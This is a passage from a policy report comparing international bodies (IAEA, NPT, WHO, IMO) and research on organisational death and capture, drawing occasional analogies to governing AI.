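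Even with 120 acceptances, the amendment would not take effect until the Board and the Conference had each approved, by 90% of those voting, a list assigning every member to a region. Arab governments did not want the list to put Israel in the Middle East group before a peace settlement, and the high threshold helps them prevent this. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said that its very existence would be too sensitive, and others said that several existed.

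This fault has been known since at least 1977, when African and Middle Eastern members began asking for the extra seats. In 1988 a working group considered six ways of sharing out seats, including by population and by nuclear capacity, and judged it futile to rely on any one of them. The existing Board members had little reason to dilute their own influence. The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted the amendment. Neither has Iran, one of the Board's harshest critics, which wants a more thorough overhaul.

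The Additional Protocol had two advantages over this amendment. Powerful governments wanted it because they feared missing another secret nuclear weapons program like Iraq's. It also improved inspections with every country that joined, whereas the amendment has no effect until enough countries accept it.

A country that belongs to no regional group cannot be elected to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Kazakhstan tried for about 30 years to join a group. In 2025 it threatened to contest a Board seat that the Philippines expected to get, and the Far East group then admitted it. Twelve countries still have no group.

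### Making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent

The NPT began with something close to a sunset clause. Italy and West Germany, among others, did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently, so the drafters required a conference after 25 years to decide how long to extend the treaty. In May 1995 more than 170 countries agreed, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely.

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty deliberately extended it indefinitely. A country deciding whether to build a bomb must consider what its neighbours may do in 20 years, and a treaty that might lapse would have been less reassuring. Some developing countries preferred a series of fixed periods, because the nuclear powers would then have had to show progress on disarmament before each renewal. But Canada had already gathered signatures from a majority of the parties in support of an indefinite extension, so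 holding out would have achieved little.

In return, members got more substantive regular reviews, a promise to finish a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution supporting a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Negotiators finished the treaty in 1996, but it is still not in force, and the zone does not exist.

The extension bound countries unequally. Countries without nuclear weapons made their promise permanent. The five nuclear powers kept their special status and a duty, with no deadline, to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined the treaty.

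Any member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Changing the treaty is harder, because an amendment needs a majority of members, including all five nuclear powers and every member that sits on the IAEA's Board at the time. Members have never amended it.

### Who can influence the agency?

Poorer countries have complained about the reserved Board seats from the start. In 1956 an Indian delegate feared that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a new "colonial situation". In the talks on the second enlargement, the United States itself described the reserved seats as "11 de facto permanent members". This was not quite accurate, since the Board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt in 1977. The countries in these seats are also a minority of the Board, so they need other members'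 votes to pass anything.

Large contributors have more direct power through their funding. The United States, which pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, suspended its participation and payments in 1982 after the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, and resumed them the following year. If all 35 Board members vote, 12 of them can also block the whole budget.

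The agency has no spies and often depends on governments for clues about where to look. A government could steer inspectors towards its enemies and away from its friends. But the agency can check what governments tell it. In March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq anyway, and in 2005 the United States tried to stop ElBaradei from serving a third term.

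Information can leak the other way too. In the 1990s American intelligence officers used a separate UN inspection team in Iraq for their own eavesdropping. Iran now worries about something similar. In November 2026 it complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to protect what inspectors learn, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*.

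Several governments have accused the agency of bias. In 1961 the Soviet Union objected to an "automatic voting majority" of Western powers and their allies. Iran has complained about the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership", while American officials thought ElBaradei was too soft on Iran. These complaints from opposing sides suggest that no single government controls the agency, but they don't show that it is fair, because each side could be right about different decisions.

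### North Korea and Iran in 2026

North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009. The agency now follows the country's programme through satellite images and public information, which are enough to spot large buildings. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the agency saw a new extension at the Yongbyon complex go up between mid-September and late October.

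Detecting North Korea's nuclear weapons program has not stopped it. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and a panel of experts monitored them under a mandate that had to be renewed regularly. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal and the panel closed. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries then set up a monitoring team outside the UN, which can publish evidence but has no authority from the Security Council.

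Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its nuclear programme and accept wider inspections in return for sanctions relief. The agency confirmed Iran's first steps in January 2016, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to a timeline from the American broadcaster KVIA.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the bombing. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

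The agency has also lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Its director, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only recent quarterly inspections were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

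The two sides blame each other for the gap. At the Board in November, the United States and three European countries accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States and Israel had bombed Iran again in February 2026, and Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. Iran is still obliged to accept safeguards, but a country that expects its enemies to bomb whatever inspectors find has a strong reason to refuse inspections.

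The 2015 deal came close to Baruch's idea of penalties that no permanent member could veto. UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany started this procedure in August 2025. The sanctions returned a month later but did not bring the inspectors back, and Russia and China dispute that the procedure was lawful.

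Iran may now leave the NPT. On 12 November 2026, the clerical body that oversees its supreme leader called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). Eleven days later, the chair of parliament's national security committee said parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

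### The bodies around the agency

Other organisations have addressed some of the IAEA's faults. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and on what terms. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group added rules for equipment with both civilian and military uses. Its members did not need a treaty, because each could change its own export controls.

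The group is also easier for a powerful member to influence. It has 48 members, decides by consensus, and leaves out most of the countries its rules affect. In 2008 it exempted India from its ban on nuclear sales to countries without full safeguards, after the United States lobbied heavily for the exemption.

Euratom, the European nuclear community, has its own inspectors, and EU institutions can penalise companies that break the rules. Euratom also formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use in the EU. This slightly resembles the 1946 plan, though companies keep the right to use the material. The IAEA coordinates its inspections with Euratom's. This arrangement helped persuade West Germany and Italy to join the NPT, because they did not want to rely on outside inspectors alone.

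Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991, when neither belonged to the NPT. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. The two countries then accepted IAEA safeguards too and joined the treaty later in the 1990s. The regional agency thus built trust where the global treaty did not yet apply. It has also helped both countries avoid a stricter rule. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted their arrangement as an alternative to the Additional Protocol for buying sensitive technology, and neither country had adopted the protocol by the end of 2024.

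Nuclear governance is a regime complex with a strong agency, the IAEA, at its center. It is also fairly polycentric, since regional inspectors work with the IAEA and exporters require its safeguards as a condition of sale.

### What depends on uranium

Much of this system works because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can weigh. The agency assumes that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can wipe up with a cloth years later and a laboratory can detect. Few countries make the equipment, so exporters can withhold it.

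Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. They are scarce, and inspectors could count them, but a count would not reveal what the owners were running on them. A trained model cannot be weighed and leaves no physical residue. Copying it also leaves the original intact, so inspectors could not detect the copy by checking whether anything was missing, as they can with uranium. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but in the invented testing case, the computation needed for a dangerous model fell below the threshold.

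Iran shows how much inspectors need continuous access even to physical material. Its missing uranium would fit in a truck, and nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where all of it is. If inspectors return, they will have to find it and measure it again. If an AI model had been copied, inspectors could confirm that the original was still in the data centre and still not know how many copies existed elsewhere.

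Other features of the nuclear system do not depend on uranium. Governments could give any agency majority voting, let neighbours inspect each other, write a model agreement that countries join one at a time, or arrange penalties that return unless members vote to lift them. But someone would still have to establish that a country had broken the rules, and nuclear inspectors have relied on measuring nuclear material to do that.

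## Health and shipping: industry influence on two UN agencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets rules for ships, are the main international bodies in their fields, but neither has inspectors like the IAEA's. The WHO relies heavily on outside experts, some of whom also work for drug companies. The IMO relies on national delegations, some of which include people from the shipping industry. Critics say industry has captured both agencies.

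### The pandemic declaration of 2009

In April 2009 a new influenza virus called H1N1, or swine flu, began to spread. On 11 June the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a pandemic after consulting an emergency committee of outside experts. The declaration automatically triggered contracts for vaccine production, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Lashes Out as Council of Europe Preps Hearing on Flu Pandemic* (2010). Governments had signed such contracts in advance to get vaccine early.

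The pandemic was much milder than planners had feared. France had ordered 94 million vaccine doses and cancelled 50 million of them in January 2010. Governments also had billions of dollars' worth of unused antiviral drugs.

A year after the declaration, the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published an investigation of the WHO's advisers. According to the journal's editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, Roche, which makes the antiviral drug Tamiflu, was paying an influenza expert for consultancy and lectures when that expert wrote the WHO's guidance on using antivirals in a pandemic. The expert advised in the guidance that countries planning to use these drugs would need to stockpile them. Most of the advisers had disclosed their industry ties elsewhere, but the WHO had not published those ties.

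The WHO also kept the names of the emergency committee's 16 members secret. According to Time, it said this stopped industry from influencing or targeting them. Secrecy does make it harder for lobbyists to approach members, but a company that already employed a member might have learned of the appointment anyway, while journalists and other scientists could not check the member's interests.

Critics also noticed that in May 2009 the WHO had removed a reference to huge numbers of deaths when describing a pandemic. The WHO maintained that its formal criteria had always depended on how far a virus spread. H1N1 had reached dozens of countries by June, so it met those criteria.

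### What the reviewers found

The BMJ investigation documented the payments and the WHO's silence about them, but it did not show that the payments had changed the WHO's advice. Medical Xpress (2010) pointed out that the journalists suggested such influence without direct evidence.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members are national legislators, also investigated. In *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), a resolution of 24 June, it criticised national governments and EU authorities as well as the WHO, and complained of wasted public money, unjustified fear and "grave shortcomings" in transparency. It was more cautious about the drug companies, referring only to their "possible influence".

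The legislators wanted health bodies to publish every expert's interests and keep anyone with a conflict of interest out of sensitive decisions. They also suggested a public fund for independent research and advice, which drug companies might have to pay into.

Chan said commercial interests had never entered her decisions, "not for one second", but she accepted that the WHO needed stricter rules for dealing with industry (Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO's Chan Responds to Allegations of Misconduct on Flu Pandemic* (2010)). She had already proposed an independent review in January 2010.

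Harvey Fineberg, the president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired that review. His committee opened its plenary sessions to governments, campaigners and the press, as WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) describes. It heard from Roche, Novartis and other manufacturers, and from critics such as the BMJ's editor and Paul Flynn, the British politician who had led the Council of Europe's inquiry. John Mackenzie, who had chaired the emergency committee, was one of the review committee's first members. He had to resign from the review, and he also appeared before it as a witness.

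Zarocostas (2011), in *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled*, reports that the review criticised the WHO for failing to manage possible conflicts of interest but found no evidence of "attempted or actual influence" by commercial interests on the WHO's advice or decisions. *International Health Regulations*, by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, also reports that the review found no evidence of malfeasance by WHO staff.

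This is good evidence against capture, though not conclusive. The committee could read the WHO's internal documents but could not make drug companies hand over theirs. The conflicts of interest and the secrecy are well established, but the claim that companies steered the WHO remains an allegation. Officials facing a new virus also had good reason to prepare for the worst, which could explain the overreaction without industry influence. Five years later, critics said the WHO had reacted too slowly, because it waited until August 2014 to declare an emergency over an Ebola outbreak it had known about since March.

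### When one international body examines another

The Council of Europe had no authority over the WHO. In *Horizontal Review between International Organizations*, Deshman (2011) uses "horizontal review" for cases like this, in which one international organisation examines whether another is transparent and accountable. Deshman found that such reviews are relatively rare, but more likely when the two bodies differ in their membership, in how their members share power, or in whose interests they represent.

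European countries sent legislators to the Parliamentary Assembly, but representatives of the executive branch spoke for them at the WHO. Health ministries had bought the vaccine, so they had less reason than legislators to ask whether it had been a waste of money. The two groups also had different ideas of what the WHO was for and who it should answer to.

The scholar Rosa Raffaelli questioned whether the case strictly counts as horizontal review. Deshman's rejoinder, *Horizontal Review between International Organizations* (2013), treats this as an apparent disagreement between two people who broadly agree.

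The WHO named the members of its H1N1 emergency committee in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over, and it has named the members of later emergency committees. In 2011 its member states endorsed the Fineberg review's 15 recommendations, according to WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response*. In 2016 they adopted rules that stop companies from lending staff to the agency.

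The WHO changed its practice within months of the criticism, but its members took 15 years to put the change into international law. In 2024 they amended the health regulations to require the director-general to tell them who sits on an emergency committee. The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, such as the United States.

It is unclear how much credit the Council of Europe deserves. The health regulations were due for their first review in 2010 anyway, and the BMJ was asking for the same information. Still, the Council's legislators made it harder for the WHO to dismiss the criticism as a conspiracy theory. Another AI forum made up of the same ministries and companies would be less likely to provide this kind of check.

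### Money with conditions

Donors can also influence the WHO by restricting how it spends their money. In 2020–2021, members' compulsory dues supplied less than a fifth of its income. Most of the rest came from voluntary contributions, and donors had earmarked about 88% of these for particular programmes or places. The WHO cannot move such money to a problem that donors have neglected.

Earmarking lets a donor shape what the WHO works on without persuading a majority of its members that the work matters most. It also makes staff depend on particular donors to keep their programmes running. Earmarking is not capture in itself, because the money can go to goals that members have already chosen. The Gates Foundation, one of the largest donors, has given much of its WHO funding for polio, which members had already decided to eradicate.

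In 2010, the Council of Europe's legislators asked governments to give the WHO stable funding. WHO members have since agreed to raise their dues by 20% for 2024–2025 and again for 2026–2027, and they want dues to cover half the core budget by about 2030. However, the United States, long the largest government donor, left the WHO in January 2026. The other members had already cut the planned budget for 2026–2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. If dues do not make up for the lost funding, the WHO could depend more on its remaining donors.

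### Who speaks for a country at the IMO?

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country, and the ship sails under that country's flag and is mostly subject to its rules. Registries charge fees, so they compete for owners. More than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage is registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, although most of the owners are elsewhere.

A private company in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry, and its staff have represented the country at the IMO. The islands are among the places most at risk from rising seas. In 2015 their foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to London himself to ask for a global limit on shipping emissions.

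*Governance at the International Maritime Organisation* (2018), a report by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, found that governments could appoint shipping company employees to their delegations and let them decide the country's position. The IMO had no rule on conflicts of interest, and journalists could not name speakers without their consent. Members pay dues based largely on the tonnage of their registered ships, and five countries with large registries supplied about 44% of the total. In 2017, the research group InfluenceMap found business representatives in nearly a third of the national delegations at a meeting of the IMO's environment committee.

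Tonnage also matters when members change the main treaty on pollution from ships:

| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Postponing a session | A simple majority of votes cast |
| Adopting an amendment on air pollution | Two-thirds of the treaty parties that vote |
| Stopping the amendment after adoption | Objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's tonnage |

An amendment takes effect without further ratification unless it is blocked at the last step. The three largest shipping registries would need the support of only one or two others to block a rule that most countries wanted.

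This is strong evidence of access but weaker evidence of capture, because Transparency International described a risk of undue influence and did not trace a particular decision to a company. A government that earns money from its registry may also agree with shipowners without being pressured.

The same procedure has allowed some quick corrections. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke up off France and spilled thousands of tonnes of oil. IMO members agreed in April 2001 to retire single-hull tankers sooner, and the rule took effect in September 2002. They tightened it again after the *Prestige* sank off Spain. Both times the EU was preparing stricter rules of its own, which gave other countries and shipowners a reason to accept a global one.

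### The net-zero vote

In April 2025 IMO members approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would set two limits, one stricter than the other, on the greenhouse gases from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on how far over they were. The money would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

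The plan still needed formal adoption in October. A week before the vote, three US cabinet secretaries threatened its supporters with visa restrictions, commercial penalties and bans on their ships entering American ports. They also said they were considering sanctions on officials, according to TerraDaily. Separately, the United States proposed that silence no longer count as acceptance of an amendment (Renewable Matter's *United States halted the adoption of the Net Zero Framework*). That would have removed the feature that let the tanker rules take effect so quickly.

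On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that 57 countries voted in favour, including some that had backed the framework in April, and 49 voted against. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, broke with most of the EU and abstained, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*.

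Nobody can say how many votes the threats changed. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* mentions growing reports of bullying, but some governments may instead have reconsidered because of the cost. The framework might have failed even without the adjournment, because adoption needed two-thirds of the votes and fewer than half of those voting wanted to continue.

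IMO (2025) announced that members would spend the next year working towards consensus on the Net-Zero Framework. American officials spent part of that year trying to end the plan. A draft State Department cable, described in E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*, argued for dropping the framework before any new discussion began. According to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026), the framework still came through talks in September 2026 largely intact. Researchers at University College London told Ship & Bunker that most of the countries that spoke at a working group in November supported the framework's design (*IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text*, 2026).

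That month Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, estimated that the framework could cost shipping $53–265 billion a year. She wanted a single target, voluntary compliance and no IMO fund (Ship & Bunker, *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"*, 2026). She also warned countries with large registries that supporting the original plan could cost them "billions of dollars", according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026).

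Members had kept 4 December free for a vote but used the day for ordinary negotiations. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, thought forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and certification. The IMO's rules allow a majority to overrule objectors, but by not voting, its members gave the objectors much the same power they have in the climate talks.

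The meeting ended with a three-page outline, which Dominguez called "not agreed text" (The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026)). Ships would start with one limit instead of two, as the United States wanted. Companies could invest in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund, as the framework would have required. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) traces this idea to a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and negotiators will return to them in April 2027.

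Members are also considering regular reviews of the limits based on which fuels are available, which would make later corrections easier. But the change of plan was not a response to experience, because no ship has ever had to follow the framework.

The documented pressure against the deal came from governments, not from shipping companies as a group. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said it was disappointed by the delay and wanted one global rule, although some large owners had opposed the framework. The American threats to punish other countries' officials went well beyond arguing openly for national interests, and they helped to turn the IMO away from a plan that its members had approved for reaching their own climate target. The United States never gained control of the agency, but it made voting against its wishes riskier for other countries.

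### Does a single agency make capture cheaper?

A company can gain more by influencing a central agency than by influencing a single government. One WHO declaration triggered vaccine contracts in many countries. Without it, manufacturers would have had to persuade each government separately. But the governments had chosen to tie their contracts to the declaration. Poland's health minister refused to buy the vaccine on the manufacturers' terms, and the WHO's rules did not prevent this.

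Splitting the WHO into several agencies would not necessarily have produced independent advice either. The BMJ found that two experts who gave opinions to the European drug regulator as it decided whether to license Tamiflu had also featured in Roche's marketing material. There are few influenza specialists, so the same ones tend to advise every agency. The same may happen with the experts who write AI benchmarks.

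The IMO is easy to influence because a few registries have so much weight in it. A government that wants to stop a rule can concentrate its threats on them. The registries are vulnerable because if American ports turned away Liberian or Panamanian ships, the owners could quickly move them to another flag. Spreading votes or dues more evenly would make such pressure harder to apply without creating a second agency.

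A single agency is easier to monitor, but only if outsiders pay attention and can see how it works. The WHO's prominence drew scrutiny from a medical journal and a parliamentary inquiry within a year of the declaration. The IMO received far less attention for decades, and its restrictions on reporting made scrutiny harder.

The problem was also easier to fix at the WHO because disclosing the names of a committee's members hurt no powerful government. A rule against company employees in IMO delegations would need support from some of the governments that appoint them. The two cases suggest that a single agency is a more valuable target for companies. They also suggest that member states can undo the damage fairly quickly only if outsiders can see the records and the people who benefit cannot block the remedy.

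Openness did much less to limit pressure from the United States, which made its threats in public. Separate rules offer some protection against such pressure. Since 2024 the EU has charged ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports, whatever flag they fly, without needing the IMO's permission. But a regional body can yield to pressure too. In 2012 the EU suspended a similar charge on flights to and from other continents after the United States, China and India objected.

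Tuvalu's foreign minister has said island states are willing to "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the International Court of Justice. An opinion from the court could strengthen their legal case, but it would not protect a country's ships from American sanctions.

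## How often international bodies die, change or are captured: large samples and models

The main trade, nuclear, health and shipping agencies are large, well known and still operating. Studying only survivors can make international bodies look more permanent than they are, so it helps to compare these cases with samples that include small organisations and ones that no longer exist. Simple models can also help show what must be true for several bodies to be safer than one.

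### Death, replacement and stagnation

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. These had lasted 23 years on average.

The study gives a cause for 211 of these deaths:

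| How the organisation ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A new organisation replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It became inactive | 48 |
| It merged with another organisation or joined it | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

Nearly half of these organisations passed some or all of their work to another body. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that governments may replace an organisation to get around members who block its reform, but leaves this for others to test. The idea fits the trade case, where the United States and the European Community left the old trade agreement for the WTO. A veto inside an organisation is therefore less of an obstacle to reform when the states that matter most are willing to leave together.

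A smaller share of global organisations died than of regional ones (28% compared with 41%). Of the organisations that existed in 1914, 9 of the 12 European ones died as a result of the First World War and its aftermath, but only 4 of the 25 global ones did. Only 2 of the 19 technical organisations died. A global body may survive a crisis because some of its members still need it. But successful organisations also attract members, so a large membership may be partly a result of success.

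These results suggest that a global AI agency would be hard to get rid of, whether or not it worked well. They are weaker evidence about the UN's AI panel and Dialogue, because the sample leaves out bodies that other international organisations created. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites earlier research covering 1981–1992 that found a significantly higher death rate among such offshoots.

Some organisations survive without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) used data from 1948 to 2013 to examine 70 organisations that aimed to promote free trade among their members. Gray classed an active organisation as alive if its members traded at least as much as their wealth, distance and other basic features would predict, and as a zombie if they traded less. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

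This measure can mislead when an organisation has taken on a different role. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade, but many observers think it has the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Still, the number of zombies suggests that governments often leave a failing body alone instead of repairing or closing it. The G7's code for AI developers could also fail and be left in place.

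Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract good staff and let them act independently. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Guyana when the country was relatively prosperous. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the region, with a high rate of violent crime in the capital, and the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts. An AI agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and borrowing experts from those companies instead would make it easier to capture.

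### Which designs last?

In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) studied a sample of 150 organisations. Thirty-six died, new organisations replaced 16, and existing ones absorbed 9. A secretariat of more than 50 people was the clearest protection against death. Other things being equal, organisations with large secretariats had roughly a tenth to a quarter of the risk of death of those with smaller ones.

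Only four of the large organisations in the sample died. Major upheavals ended three of them: the League of Nations, the Soviet bloc's economic council and the commission that oversaw the Rhineland after the First World War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, promoted the use of computers. It closed because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO was competing with it, and a new AI agency could face both problems.

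A large staff can help members reach compromises and can find new work for an organisation when its old work runs out. Staff also have jobs to protect, and may be just as good at saving an organisation that ought to close.

Debre and Dijkstra expected flexible treaties to help organisations survive, but clauses on withdrawal, amendment and expiry made no measurable difference. This is consistent with the evidence from the ozone treaty, where a good amendment rule made correction much faster. Debre and Dijkstra recorded whether a treaty had such clauses, not how many members had to agree to a change, so their measure does not distinguish the ozone treaty's quick adjustments from the IAEA's stalled amendment. They also measured survival, and an organisation can survive for decades with a bad rule.

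Organisations with majority voting were more likely to die in their early years than those that decided by consensus, but less likely after about ten years. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions need time to settle before they can prevent deadlock.

### Rules with an end date

Governments rarely let an organisation's founding treaty run out, but they often put end dates on other agreements. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, more than half of which had an end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, which uses the same research, puts the share at over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. About 70% of the agreements allowed members to withdraw, and 19% had escape clauses, which let a member set aside an obligation in difficult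 circumstances.

The coffee agreements show how an expiry date can help members correct an agreement. In 1962, exporting countries agreed on quotas that also determined their voting power. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while many African countries expected to grow more coffee and wanted room to expand. They could all accept the quotas because the agreement would end and they would bargain again. Members changed the shares in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The IAEA's members, who have no such deadline, have been waiting since 1999 for a new distribution of Board seats.

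End dates may also make agreements easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that negotiations took twice as long when an agreement had no end date. Governments presumably bargain harder over terms they expect to bind them for longer.

Madison's worry about a gap between old and new rules still applies. In 1989 coffee exporters and importers could not agree on new quotas, and prices fell sharply. Koremenos counts the end of the coffee cartel as a success because the problems that led to it had been solved, but many growers lost income. An AI treaty could reduce this risk if only its testing threshold expired, while the agency, its laboratories and its duty to publish results stayed in place.

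### Leaving, and starting something else

A country that cannot change an organisation can usually leave it. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a study of withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, found that a single departure did not always affect how long an organisation lasted, but several departures raised the risk that it would end. When the dominant country in a region left, the remaining members sometimes reformed the organisation and made it stronger.

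On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), no longer served American interests. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it, including the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Freedom Online Coalition and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding as far as the law permits.

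Earlier withdrawals may be a poor guide to what happens next, because few departing members pay as much as the United States. If Debre and Dijkstra are right, the bodies with the smallest staffs are most at risk. Researchers usually wait for ten years of inactivity before they count an organisation as dead, so it will take time to find out. But the United States has already ordered withdrawal from dozens of bodies on the same day, which shows that having many bodies does not stop a powerful government from abandoning many at once.

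Companies and campaign groups also set up bodies of their own. Abbott, Green and Keohane (2016), in *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance*, report that private regulators and informal networks have expanded rapidly, while the growth of formal intergovernmental organisations has slowed. In an earlier version of this work, Abbott and colleagues say this is partly because intergovernmental organisations expand to protect their "turf", which leaves less room for new ones, while private bodies are more nimble and look for subjects where they have few competitors.

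The evidence comes from climate policy, but the argument also makes sense for AI. A central agency might discourage governments from founding rival agencies without discouraging companies from writing their own standards on subjects it had not yet covered. Private standards are easier to replace because no parliament has to ratify the change. They also let companies influence the rules without first capturing a public body.

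### How common is capture?

Capture is harder to count than death because a captured body keeps meeting and publishing. Researchers have found one good way to test for capture of international lenders, using membership of the UN Security Council. Ten of the Council's 15 members serve two-year terms, and when a country serves often depends more on regional rotation and diplomacy than on its economy. If lenders considered only economic need, a Council seat should make little difference to a country's loans.

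In *Global Horse Trading* (2009), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland studied 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary members of the UN Security Council were more likely to take part in International Monetary Fund (IMF) programmes, even after allowing for other economic and political factors. A companion study found that temporary members also received more World Bank projects. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), by the same three researchers, covered up to 314 IMF loan arrangements with 101 countries and found that Council members faced about 30% fewer conditions than other borrowers.

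Dreher and his colleagues conclude that the IMF's largest shareholders use its loans to gain influence over the Council. Similarly, Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% when it joined the Council, and by more in years with important diplomatic events.

This is better evidence of capture than most of the individual cases, because it compares what the lender did with what it would probably have done without the political pressure. It doesn't prove that anyone traded a particular loan for a particular vote. The pattern appears only across many loans, so someone looking at a single loan would probably have noticed nothing unusual. If an AI body published all its testing decisions, researchers could check in the same way whether models from powerful countries passed more easily.

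The loans also show how influence can pass between organisations. The IMF and the Security Council have different staff, members and rules, but some of the same governments are powerful in both. An AI safety body could face similar pressure from a government that wanted votes in a trade or security forum.

Diego Hernandez (2017), in *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans when a country also received Chinese aid. Having another source of money helps a government refuse harmful conditions, but also conditions meant to prevent waste or corruption. If AI developers could choose their tester, they could likewise avoid a captured one or look for an easier test.

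### A model of local and global penalties

Most of Elinor Ostrom's evidence came from fieldwork and laboratory games. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compares local and global institutions in a mathematical model with 100 players, who form groups of four. Each player can give up a tenth of their money for a common goal, and a group succeeds if at least three of its members contribute. If it fails, everyone in the group risks losing all the money they have left.

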